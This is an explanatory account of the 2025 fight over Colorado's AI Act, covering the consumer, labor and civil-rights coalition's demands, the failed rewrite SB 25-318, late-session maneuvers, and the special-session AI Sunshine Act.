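# The Consumer, Labor and Civil-Rights Coalition Defending Colorado's AI Act in 2025

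## What the 2024 law required and what the coalition wanted changed

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first broad US state law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, medical care and similar matters. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it on May 17, 2024, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. During 2025, technology companies, business groups and Polis tried to weaken or postpone it. A coalition of consumer, labor, civil-rights, disability and privacy groups opposed these efforts. Its members included Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado and the workers' law firm Towards Justice. The legislature delayed the law to June 30, 2026, then replaced it before it took effect.

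### Which decisions and systems the law covered

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) uses two definitions to set its scope. A "consequential decision" is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, on what terms or at what cost a Colorado resident gets education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. A "high-risk artificial intelligence system" is one that makes such a decision or is a "substantial factor" in making it. Advocates usually prefer the term "automated decision system", meaning software whose score, ranking or recommendation informs or replaces a human decision.

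The law counted a factor as substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in making the decision, and it could alter the outcome. This test was easy to meet. A tenant-screening score would qualify even if the landlord also read references and pay stubs, provided the score could have changed the decision.

The law exempted systems meant for a "narrow procedural task". It also exempted calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, databases and a dozen or so other common technologies, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. Insurers subject to Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks whose regulators examined them under equivalent standards.

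### What companies had to do

The law placed duties on developers, which make or substantially modify AI systems, and on deployers, meaning the employers, lenders, landlords and agencies that use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful different treatment or impact, on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability, that results from using an AI system.

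A developer had to give its customers documentation that described the kind of data used to train the system, the system's known limits, how the developer had tested it for discrimination, and how people should monitor it in use. The developer also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems. If the developer learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer.

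The law required a deployer to have a risk management program and to complete an impact assessment, which was a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. The deployer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification.

The remaining duties were owed to the person affected by the decision. An employer that used software to rank applicants for a warehouse job, for example, would have to tell each applicant before the decision that it was using such a system and describe it in plain language. If it rejected an applicant, it would have to give her the principal reasons, including how far the system contributed and what data it used. She could correct any wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

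The 2024 law partly exempted firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees. They did not need a risk-management program, their own impact assessment or a website statement if they did not train the AI system on their own data, kept to its intended uses and passed along the developer's impact assessment. They still had to use reasonable care, notify consumers, explain adverse decisions, and let consumers correct their data and appeal.

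Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A violation counted as an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection statute, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation; SB 24-205 itself doesn't specify an amount. A company that followed the law's requirements was presumed to have used reasonable care, and one that found and cured its own violation while following a recognized risk framework had a defense. The law gave individuals no private right of action, meaning they could not sue over a violation themselves, but it preserved any claims they already had under other laws.

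### A signature "with reservations"

Polis wrote to lawmakers that he was signing "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). He feared a patchwork of state rules. He also objected to a "complex compliance regime", according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. His administration had wanted a task force instead of a law. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

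Polis objected to more than the law's paperwork. He also urged legislators to "reexamine" the idea of judging algorithmic discrimination by the results of using a system, according to JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*. He signed the law expecting the legislature to rewrite it, and had told reporters that the long wait before the start date left ample time for improvements, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Supporters of the law's provisions had about 21 months to defend them.

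### The letter of December 2024

Consumer and labor groups began organizing that fall. On December 10, 2024, thirteen organizations published an open letter. EPIC's *Advocacy groups call on Colorado lawmakers to strengthen the state’s AI Act* (2024) announced it. Consumer Reports noted that the organizations sent the letter to legislators and to the state's AI task force, which was then studying the law.

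Six signatories came from Colorado. Three were labor organizations: the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's federation of unions; the teachers' union AFT-Colorado; and Teamsters Local 455. Towards Justice litigates for workers, the ACLU of Colorado works on civil liberties, and the Colorado Fiscal Institute studies tax and budget policy. The other seven signatories were national groups. Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America advocate for consumers, and the American Association of People with Disabilities advocates for disabled people. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the Center for Democracy & Technology work on privacy and digital rights, and TechEquity Action works on the technology industry's effects on workers and renters. The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank.

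In the letter, which Consumer Federation of America also published, the groups named five provisions to keep:

- the broad definition of covered systems;
- notice to the people whom a system judges;
- impact assessments;
- the right to an explanation and to a human appeal;
- the attorney general's power to write rules.

The coalition then asked for five changes, all of which would have made the law stricter. "Labor and consumer groups opposed the original version of the bill", it reminded legislators in a set of slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*. Many of the provisions that industry now wanted to remove were compromises those groups had accepted reluctantly. The coalition's example was the trade-secret exemption. The original bill let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", while the final version covered only trade secrets and required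 companies to tell consumers when they withheld something. The groups still thought the exemption was unnecessary and said they would try to remove it if anyone reopened the subject.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told The Colorado Sun that the bill was as good as he could hope for, given its origins in model legislation by "an HR tech company". That company, Workday, said it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut, whose similar bill influenced Colorado's, but not in Colorado. Consumer Reports applauded the signing, though it too asked for changes. It pointed out that the law never defined "narrow procedural task", so a company might claim that screening out résumés was one.

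### The five changes

The coalition's most far-reaching request was to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory decision systems. The change would matter when a tool does harm despite precautions. Suppose a hiring test unlawfully screens out blind applicants, even though the employer has completed every assessment the law requires. Under the duty of care, the attorney general would have to overcome a presumption that the employer acted reasonably, while under a ban the unlawful result would be enough to prove a violation.

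The groups argued in the slides that American law already prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to avoid it. They thought a softer rule for software would be backwards, because one biased system can violate the rights of thousands or millions of people. They added that the Supreme Court had said fifty years earlier that discrimination does not require intent. That claim is too broad, because the Court was ruling on employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and it still requires proof of intent for claims under the Constitution's equal protection clause. SB 24-205 also preserved existing civil-rights claims and confined its presumption to the attorney general's own cases, so an applicant who could already sue under employment law could still do so. A ban would have added a second route to liability, without the presumption.

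The 2024 law classed violations as unfair trade practices but removed the consumer's right to sue that normally comes with them. The groups wanted to restore that right and allow local district attorneys to enforce the law. They also wanted to limit the defense for cured violations to inadvertent ones that affected fewer than 100 consumers and that reasonable diligence could not have caught.

The groups thought the requirement for a "plain language description" left companies too much discretion. They wanted companies to disclose in their notices which personal traits a system measures, how it measures them, and why those traits bear on the decision. They also wanted explanations to be actionable, as under Minnesota's privacy law, which lets people learn what they might have done to get a different result. The groups said a company that could not explain a decision in that way should not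 be allowed to use the system.

The groups wanted impact assessments to test validity, meaning whether a tool measures what it is supposed to. They also wanted the assessments to cover violations of labor, privacy, accessibility and consumer protection law, as well as discrimination. Their list of harms included the targeting of union organizers, which no test for racial or sex bias would detect.

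The groups' last request was to close loopholes. They thought the 50-employee threshold for exempting small firms was far too high compared with other civil-rights and labor laws, and they wanted no exemption for a small firm that used its system on large numbers of people. They objected to a clause that let a company refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer", since consumers can presumably judge their own interests better. They also wanted to cut back the presumptions and defenses described above.

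### Why "controlling factor" worried them

The groups also spent much of their presentation defending the law's existing substantial-factor test. Legislators were hearing proposals to narrow it, perhaps to systems that were a "controlling factor" in a decision. The coalition thought this would "eviscerate" the law.

The coalition argued that people usually do not know when an automated system has evaluated them, and that companies have reasons not to tell them, because such systems are unpopular, disclosure invites regulators, and a tool that does not work is embarrassing. If a law required disclosure only when the system controlled the decision, the company's own lawyer would be the first to apply that test. The lawyer would conclude that the score was one consideration among several and that a manager had the final say, even if in practice the manager approved whatever the software recommended.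 The company would therefore send no notice. Since neither the applicant nor the attorney general would learn that there was a score, nobody outside the company could challenge its reading of the law, and compliance would in effect be voluntary.

The Center for Democracy & Technology had made the same case to the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24, 2024. At the time, the bill covered only systems "specifically developed and marketed", or modified, to make a decision or be a substantial factor in one. The Center warned that a developer could avoid coverage by printing a disclaimer in its marketing materials. It asked for a test covering any use of AI that could alter the outcome. The enacted wording, "capable of altering", is very close to that request, so the coalition was defending a point it had already won.

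The argument is a good one, but it also applies to a broad definition. A company could still decide in private that its tool performs a "narrow procedural task", or that its output could never have altered anything. A broad definition makes such conclusions harder to reach honestly, but outsiders still can't see them, so the groups tied the definition to stronger enforcement.

### The evidence from New York City

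The coalition pointed to Local Law 144, New York City's ordinance on hiring algorithms, as a warning. The law, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of covered tools, post the results and notify applicants. But it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. As a result, two employers can use the same software and only one may be covered. A controlling-factor test would work in roughly the same way.

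For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied 391 employers drawn at random from a list built mainly from firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched these firms' websites and job-board profiles as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per firm. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

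The coalition told legislators that companies had "almost totally ignored" the ordinance, but the study does not establish that. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided its tool was out of scope, might have posted the audit where it was hard to find on its website, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possibilities and decline to call the missing audits non-compliance. They use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether an employer complied. The sample also leans toward professional jobs, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not have seen notices that employers send only after someone applies. One co-author worked at Consumer Reports, a member of the coalition.

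But the careful version of the finding supports the coalition's case better than the exaggerated one, because the coalition's complaint was that a narrow test leaves the public unable to know who is covered. When Consumer Reports wrote to the employers in the study, 26 answered, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, but neither applicants nor researchers had any way to check.

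A later official audit suggests that weak enforcement was a second cause. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller reviewed two years of the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. City officials had found one problem in 32 posted bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. Because New York had both a narrow test and weak enforcement, its experience cannot show how much a broader test alone would have achieved. It does add support to the coalition's doubts about a law that only one public office could enforce.

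### Industry's answer

Companies saw the broad definitions as the main flaw. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 firms, wrote to Polis that the law's definition of AI could cover all software, The Colorado Sun reported. It also predicted many appeals, because rejected applicants cannot tell whether discrimination played a part and might appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse."

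BSA (2024), a trade association of business-software makers including Microsoft, Oracle and Workday, told the Senate committee that many everyday uses of AI carry little risk, such as organizing files, filling in common forms for a person to check, forecasting supplies and detecting intrusions. It wanted the law to cover only decisions about eligibility, not those affecting only cost or terms. In December 2024, BSA proposed further limits in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a marked-up copy of the law. The markup limited high-risk systems to those designed or modified "with the intended purpose" of making a consequential decision, and changed "capable of altering the outcome" to "alters the outcome".

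The complaint about routine software is weaker than the association's letter suggests. The coalition pointed out that the bare term "artificial intelligence system" mattered on its own only in the rule that companies must tell people when they are talking to a machine. Every heavier duty applied only to the narrower category of high-risk systems, and file organizers and spam filters do not ordinarily decide who gets a job. The objection is stronger for borderline tools, such as one that summarizes résumés for a recruiter who then reads them all. Such a summary assists the decision and could change it, so the law would probably apply and require an impact assessment every year, as the coalition wanted. BSA's wording would have avoided that result, but it would have created the problem the coalition feared. Showing that a score altered an outcome requires knowing what the employer would have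 decided without it, and only the employer is in a position to know that.

While defending the definition, the groups therefore warned that they would ask for a broader one if legislators reopened it. Their request could follow California's definition, which covers scores and recommendations used "to assist or replace" human judgment.

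## The regular session of 2025: a failed rewrite and a blocked delay

The task force that received the coalition's letter in December 2024 was supposed to find changes that both sides could accept. The Colorado General Assembly (2024) created it by statute, though some news reports credit Polis with assembling it. Two Democrats led it. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and author of the 2024 law, was chair, and Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the law in the House, was vice chair.

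Four of the task force's 26 members came from coalition groups: Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, and Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Business members included Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, and Ruthie Barko of TechNet, a technology trade group. The task force met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

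The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), published that February, reported apparent consensus only on a "handful of relatively minor proposed changes", which it did not list. Task force members thought they could agree on a clearer definition of consequential decisions, the list of exempt technologies, the documents that developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments. They firmly disagreed on the substantial-factor test, the duty of care, the small-business exemption, trade secrets, appeals, and the chance to cure violations. Most of the coalition's December demands concerned these disputed points.

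Titone argued at the last meeting that a company's impact mattered more than its size, according to Byte Back's *Colorado AI Impact Task Force Holds Final Hearing and Issues Report*. Her example was Pied Piper, the startup in the television show *Silicon Valley*, whose small staff affects millions of users. Industry members warned that disclosure could expose companies' secrets to competitors and foreign adversaries.

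The task force identified some possible trades. For example, some members might accept fewer reports to the attorney general if companies had to tell consumers more. Rodriguez's next bill included that trade.

### What SB 25-318 would have changed

After the task force finished, Rodriguez convened a smaller group of negotiators from industry and civil society, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. leader rolls out bill to revise year-old AI law*. He introduced SB 25-318 on April 28, nine days before the session was due to end.

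The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have repealed the duty of reasonable care for developers and deployers, along with the presumption that protected companies in cases brought by the attorney general. The coalition had wanted to replace the duty with a ban on discriminatory systems, but the bill did not include one. It redefined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that violated an existing anti-discrimination law and left companies with no general duty under the AI Act to prevent it.

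Companies would no longer have had to report discrimination to the attorney general, although he could still have demanded their records. In return, people would have received much fuller notices, including the details the coalition had requested in December about the personal traits a system measures. A landlord using a screening score, for instance, would have had to name the software and its developer. As the coalition had wanted, the bill would have barred a company from using a system if it could not provide accurate notices. The bill also met the coalition's request that impact assessments cover a tool's validity and possible violations of labor law, including the right to organize.

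The bill would have sharply narrowed the right to appeal. A person could have appealed only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. Even then, she could not have appealed if the opportunity had a preset end date or if somebody else's success necessarily meant her rejection. An applicant rejected because of a false criminal record could not have appealed once the employer had filled the last opening. The bill required an appeal to meet all of these conditions, though The Colorado Sun described them as alternatives.

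Rodriguez also split the test for coverage. The bill would still have required notices and explanations whenever a system was a substantial factor in a decision. It would have required risk programs, impact assessments, corrections and appeals only if the system made the decision or was its "principal basis", meaning that nobody with authority to change the outcome had meaningfully considered the data. This second test was close to the "controlling factor" test the coalition had warned against and had the same weakness, although people would at least have known that a system had scored them.

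The bill had two exemptions based on the size of an employer's worldwide workforce. The general exemption removed the duties concerning risk programs, impact assessments, corrections, appeals and website statements. The hiring exemption, which applied to recruiting people from outside the firm, removed every deployer duty, including notices. Both required the employer to use the system only as intended and to pass on any suitable impact assessment it had received from the developer.

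| Starting | Firms exempt under the general rule | Firms exempt when hiring |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | None | Any size |
| January 2027 | Under 500 employees | Any size |
| April 2027 | Under 500 | Under 500 |
| April 2028 | Under 250 | Under 500 |
| April 2029 | Under 100 | Under 250 |
| April 2030 | Under 100 | Under 15 |

The hiring exemption was a large concession for a labor federation to tolerate. The 2024 law required even the smallest employers to tell applicants about a covered system, while SB 25-318 would have let employers of any size skip this notice until April 2027 if they met the exemption's conditions.

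Developers would also have been exempt from most duties if they released their models openly, did not promote their systems for consequential decisions, or prohibited such use in their contracts. The Center for Democracy & Technology had warned in 2024 that disclaimers could create a similar loophole. Young companies with little revenue and investment would have been exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Government agencies stood to benefit as well. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318 Fiscal Note* (2025) concluded that the state probation division's computer systems would not count as high-risk.

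The bill would have moved the start of consumer notices from February 1 to May 1, 2026. Most other duties, and all enforcement, would have begun on January 1, 2027. For eight months, landlords and lenders would have had to give people notices, but the attorney general could not have enforced that requirement.

### Why the groups neither backed nor fought the bill

Gedye told The Colorado Sun that SB 25-318 was a "quintessential compromise bill." She told Pluribus News that it contained hard compromises for both sides, but that consumers would benefit from the more detailed notices. Kara Williams of EPIC regretted the bill's weaker right to appeal and wider exemptions, but said Coloradans were "still better protected from AI harms with this law than without it."

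Scherer was more critical, saying that industry had won nearly all the changes it wanted while public interest groups had won only a fraction of theirs. Still, he thought the law's foundation remained strong and that "this might be the best we can get right now", given the technology industry's growing influence in Washington.

The groups were just as cautious in their lobbying registrations. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO, AFT-Colorado and EPIC as "monitoring" the bill, but an association of lawyers who represent employees registered against it.

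The ACLU of Colorado and Towards Justice registered no position on SB 25-318 and did not testify at its hearing. Their later statements suggest they would have liked parts of it. In July, both joined a Consumer Reports (2025) briefing opposing a delay to the 2024 law. The groups asked for clearer notices, an end to the undefined "narrow procedural task" loophole, and removal of the presumption protecting companies. The bill would have expanded the notices, given examples of narrow procedural tasks, and repealed the presumption. But the groups insisted that consumer, labor, housing and civil-rights advocates have a say in any changes. In August, the ACLU of Colorado's *Colorado Tech and Privacy Legislation* (2025) argued that when discrimination occurs, the law should protect people and not "the entities perpetrating the harm."

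### The hearing on May 5

Rodriguez had largely given up on the rewrite by the time the Senate Business, Labor and Technology Committee took up the bill. He arrived with an amendment to replace the bill's entire contents. The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations* reported that he planned only to delay the 2024 law until April.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, none of them in favor of the bill. Saunders and three others from the Colorado Technology Association testified against it, as did a representative of the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association wanted amendments. Forseth, the only witness from a coalition group, represented the Colorado AFL-CIO and took a neutral position.

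The Colorado Sun quoted her as saying, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted." She said this was still not enough because technology companies could not agree among themselves on how the state should regulate them. She added that workers and consumers were already subject to AI, and that companies would not tell them when or how it was used.

The 90% figure was rhetorical, but the bill does support the claim that industry had won a great deal. Vivek Krishnamurthy, a law professor on the task force, thought it addressed all the concerns that business had raised. On a first reading, he also saw nothing in it for people who wanted more accountability. That was an overstatement, because the bill required new notices and banned the use of systems that companies could not explain. Forseth also had a point about industry's divisions. The Colorado Technology Association registered against the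 bill, Google and Amazon sought amendments, and the software association BSA was only monitoring it.

Saunders argued that the law would be hard to put into practice and would hurt Colorado's competitiveness because no other state would have one like it. She asked for a delay to the end of 2026. Barko objected that the substantial-factor test was still too vague and wanted to limit it to decisions without human review. The bill already did this for impact assessments and appeals, so the remaining dispute was largely over notices, which the groups cared about most. She also complained that companies would have only seven days to cure a violation. The bill was stricter here than the 2024 law, which set no deadline.

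Jenifer Waller, president of the bankers' association, said banks would have to notify customers every time they declined a card payment because of suspected fraud. Her concern had some basis in the bill, which exempted anti-fraud tools only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and expressly included banking transactions among such decisions. However, another clause preserved companies' ability to prevent and detect fraud. The bill therefore needed clearer wording, but it did not plainly require these notices.

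Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have sought amendments instead of opposing the bill. Rodriguez then abandoned even the short delay. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, proposed postponing the law to January 1, 2027, but the committee rejected the proposal 4–3, with all four Democrats opposed. A minute later, at Rodriguez's request, the committee killed the bill by voting 5–2 to postpone it indefinitely, with one Republican joining the Democrats.

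Rodriguez made the decision, which the coalition had not requested in its testimony. It still left the groups with the stronger 2024 law and its original start date, and it removed an easy route to a longer delay. According to The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025), if the committee had approved the short postponement, the full Senate might have extended it to January 2027.

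### The attorney general's case for delay

Within hours, Polis sent lawmakers a letter asking them to postpone the law until January 2027. Attorney General Phil Weiser, Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, U.S. Senator Michael Bennet and U.S. Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen also signed it. All were Democrats, so the coalition now faced much of the state's governing party as well as the technology industry. The signers said that consumer advocates and businesses needed more time to agree on a framework that would protect people without driving companies away.

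In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) had given the committee more specific reasons that day. He thought legislators had rushed the 2024 law and that the new bill did not fix it. He feared the law would burden many unprepared organizations because AI was becoming hard to separate from ordinary software. He suggested that deployers might at first only have to disclose their use of AI, leaving impact assessments to developers, with exemptions for startups and small companies. Otherwise, he warned, his department would face a "massive enforcement challenge".

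This was a serious problem for the coalition because only Weiser could enforce the law. His office had thought the original bill was too weak, but he now wanted deployers to have fewer duties. His concern about workload was reasonable, but it could also support the coalition's request to let district attorneys and affected individuals bring cases.

### How Titone ran out the clock

Supporters of a delay tried again the next night, May 6. It was too late to pass a new bill, so they tried to amend SB 25-322, which covered how the attorney general handles requests for evidence in lawsuits. Titone herself had moved it through the House Finance Committee that afternoon. At about 10:30 p.m., Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, proposed an amendment to postpone the AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Floor Amendment* (2025) would move the start date to January 1, 2027. "Cooler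 heads must prevail," he told the House, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025).

The House had to give the bill preliminary approval by midnight to leave time for a final vote on the session's last day. Majority Leader Monica Duran limited debate to one hour. Titone proposed a shorter delay, to April 14, 2026, but the proposal failed, according to Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025). The House then approved the bill, including Lindstedt's delay, on a voice vote.

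The last step was for the House to adopt a report on its preliminary vote, and members could propose amendments to that report. Duran moved to cut off further amendments, but her motion failed 30–34, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Management of Consumer Protection Claims Critical Infrastructure* (2025). Titone and Representative Yara Zokaie, another Democrat, then began offering amendments. The House rejected one 18–46 and another 12–52, the latter at 11:52 p.m. Titone was still speaking about the next one at midnight, when the bill died.

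Titone blocked the delay because its supporters had started too late. Representatives had just approved it by voice, and the 30–34 vote concerned only whether to end debate, so these votes do not show that most of them opposed the delay.

She told the House that companies had already had plenty of time to prepare, and that if lawmakers kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law". The coalition made a similar case against delay that summer, but published accounts of the night attribute the maneuver to Titone and Zokaie and mention no consumer, labor or civil-rights group. Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) reported that IBM and Motorola had registered an interest in SB 25-322 in the hours before the debate.

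The law was still due to take effect on February 1, 2026. The next regular session would not begin until January 14, 18 days before that, but Polis could call a special session sooner.

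## The special session: why the coalition backed a narrower replacement

In July 2025 the coalition was still defending the February start date. Consumer Reports, the Colorado AFL-CIO, the ACLU of Colorado, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Towards Justice wrote a two-page briefing for legislators, *What You Need to Know About Colorado’s AI Law* (2025), which Consumer Reports announced in *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*. The five organizations argued that companies would have had nearly two years to prepare by February. They accused technology and venture capital groups of demanding "the gutting of the law" in negotiations while lobbying Congress to block it for ten years. They said a delay would reward these tactics.

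The groups cited two polls from 2024. In a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 adults, overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the data. A Pew Research survey found Americans more worried that government would regulate AI too little than too much. These results suggest the law's aims were popular, but because both surveys were national, they cannot show what Coloradans thought of SB 24-205 or of a delay.

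The groups had also softened their tone since December, when they complained that the small-business exemption was too generous and that companies had too many defenses. Now they pointed to the same exemption, the defense for cured violations and the attorney general's sole power to enforce as signs that the law was easy on business. They still asked for a private right of action, but suggested more enforcement money for the attorney general as an alternative.

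By August 20 the same groups were supporting a bill to repeal the law. In between, Polis had called a special session.

### The governor's call

Polis had already sought federal action to stop the law. In May he backed a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). His spokeswoman said he wanted to block state laws "for several years" while Congress wrote national rules, though his office preferred a period shorter than ten years. The industry's attempt to get Congress to block state laws failed that summer. Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported that Polis still favored a national framework in December.

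Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Gov. Polis Eyes Special Session To Water Down AI Law* (2025) noted on July 23 that a federal tax law had given Polis another chance to change SB 24-205. H.R. 1, which President Trump signed on July 4, left Colorado's budget an estimated $783 million short. On August 6, Polis called legislators back for August 21 to repair the budget, and he put SB 24-205 on the agenda.

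Governor Polis's order appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Special Session Planning* (2025). He wrote that the law "rightly intended" to address bias but imposed high costs on governments and businesses, including nearly $5 million a year for state agencies. He asked legislators to make the law simpler and cheaper, and to consider giving companies more time.

The budget argument was weak. Five million dollars was less than 1% of the shortfall, and agencies disagreed about which of their systems the law covered. Because the legislature had so far funded only half a staff position for compliance, in the judicial department, Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) estimated that repealing the law would save just $34,490 in the current year. That estimate excludes money agencies needed but had not yet received, so the real saving could have been much larger.

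The governor's call also limited what the coalition could ask for. Bills in a special session must have a rational connection to the governor's agenda, and the AI item covered only "adjustments and reductions" to the law's fiscal and implementation impacts. A ban on discriminatory systems or a new right to sue would have been hard to fit under that item. Each legislator could request only one bill and had two days to do so.

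The coalition had one powerful ally, Rodriguez. As majority leader, he controlled the Senate calendar and could obstruct any overhaul he disliked, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis calls special session; here is what legislators will debate* (2025).

### Three rival bills

Republicans sponsored two of the competing bills, and committees rejected both on the session's first day. HB 25B-1009, by Representative Ron Weinberg, would have delayed the law to August 1, 2027 and limited it to decisions about employment and public safety. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), it would also have exempted businesses with fewer than 250 employees or less than $5 million in annual revenue, and local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents. The House committee voted it down 8–4.

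Senator Baisley's *Senate Bill 25B-008* would have replaced SB 24-205 with a declaration that existing discrimination laws apply regardless of the technology a person uses. A technology's creator or distributor would have been liable only for intentionally engaging in discrimination, directing it or knowingly aiding it. A Senate committee killed the bill 3–2.

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25B-1008* was the serious rival. Lindstedt, who had nearly won a delay in May, sponsored it with Democrats and a Republican senator, Lisa Frizell. It would have repealed SB 24-205 and, from January 2027, required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. The main disclosure rule applied to systems that communicate with a consumer to provide or deny a job, a loan, housing or a similar benefit. An employer would have had to disclose a chatbot that interviewed applicants,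 but not software that ranked their résumés in the background.

EPIC (2025) objected that the bill offered "no real protections" because it only repeated existing law. That was nearly true for people scored by hidden software. But the bill would also have let people file civil-rights complaints against developers, and would have required AI contractors to cover public bodies' losses if the contractors' products broke the rules.

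The coalition also campaigned against what a press advisory from the ACLU of Colorado (2025) called the "Big Tech Immunity Act". The advisory gives no bill number, but the name probably refers to HB 25B-1008. The ACLU of Colorado registered against that bill (FastDemocracy, *HB 25B-1008*, 2025), and Jacobin's *Colorado May Bar Consumers From Suing AI Businesses* (2025) described a bipartisan proposal that would stop consumers from suing over AI that broke consumer protection law.

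The word "immunity" does not fit HB 25B-1008 as introduced. The bill gave people no new right to sue, but neither did SB 24-205, and HB 25B-1008 expressly preserved the rights they already had. "Immunity" better described Baisley's bill, which limited developer liability.

### What the AI Sunshine Act required

The coalition's alternative was SB 25B-004, the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act. Rodriguez sponsored it in the Senate, and Titone and Representative Jennifer Bacon sponsored it in the House. Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO later wrote in *Fighting against AI Discrimination and Overreach at the State Capitol* that her federation had proposed the bill with a coalition of 50 other organizations.

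The version of *Senate Bill 25B-004* that left committee on August 21 covered the same kinds of decisions as SB 24-205 but more software. It applied to any technology that processed personal characteristics and whose output was a "contributing factor" in a decision, even if the technology was not AI or its output could not have changed the result. A landlord who glanced at a tenant score and gave it little weight would still have had to disclose it. The groups had said they would seek this broader test if legislators reopened the definition.

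Before using the system, the deployer would have had to tell the person affected the software's name, version and developer, what the decision was, and at what stage the software came in. Within 30 days of using it, the deployer would have had to give that person a list of the types and sources of personal data involved and the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the output, or all of them if there were fewer than 20. "Personal characteristics" included inferences, such as a guess about someone's reliability.

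People could also see all the personal characteristics the system had used or inferred about them, and correct inaccurate data. However, the bill did not require anyone to reconsider the decision afterward, even if an applicant proved that the software had attributed someone else's criminal record to her.

| | SB 24-205 | AI Sunshine Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | AI is a substantial factor | Software output is a contributing factor |
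| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Deployer's impact assessment | Every year | None |
| Explanation | Principal reasons for an adverse decision | Up to 20 influential characteristics, whatever the decision |
| Human appeal | Where technically feasible | None |
| Firms with fewer than 50 employees | Partly exempt | No exemption |
| Private right of action | None | None |
| Developer shares liability for a deployer's violation | No such rule | Yes, except for some misuse |

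Under the bill, a rejected borrower might have learned that her postal code and employment history were among the 20 characteristics, but the deployer would not have had to say whether either helped or hurt her, or by how much. EPIC was therefore generous in describing the bill as preserving a right to learn "how and why" a decision was made.

Developers still had to give deployers an analysis of foreseeable risks that the system would violate consumer protection or anti-discrimination law, a description of what they had done about those risks, and whatever else deployers needed to comply. A developer could hardly have written that analysis without assessing its system for discrimination, although Bloomberg Law's *Businesses Face Softer AI Rules in Potential Colorado Compromise* (2025) reported that developers would no longer have to do so proactively.

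The bill met several of the coalition's smaller demands from December. It had no trade-secret exemption and no presumption that a compliant company had acted reasonably. It also omitted the clause that made the attorney general the only enforcer, so district attorneys apparently could have brought cases.

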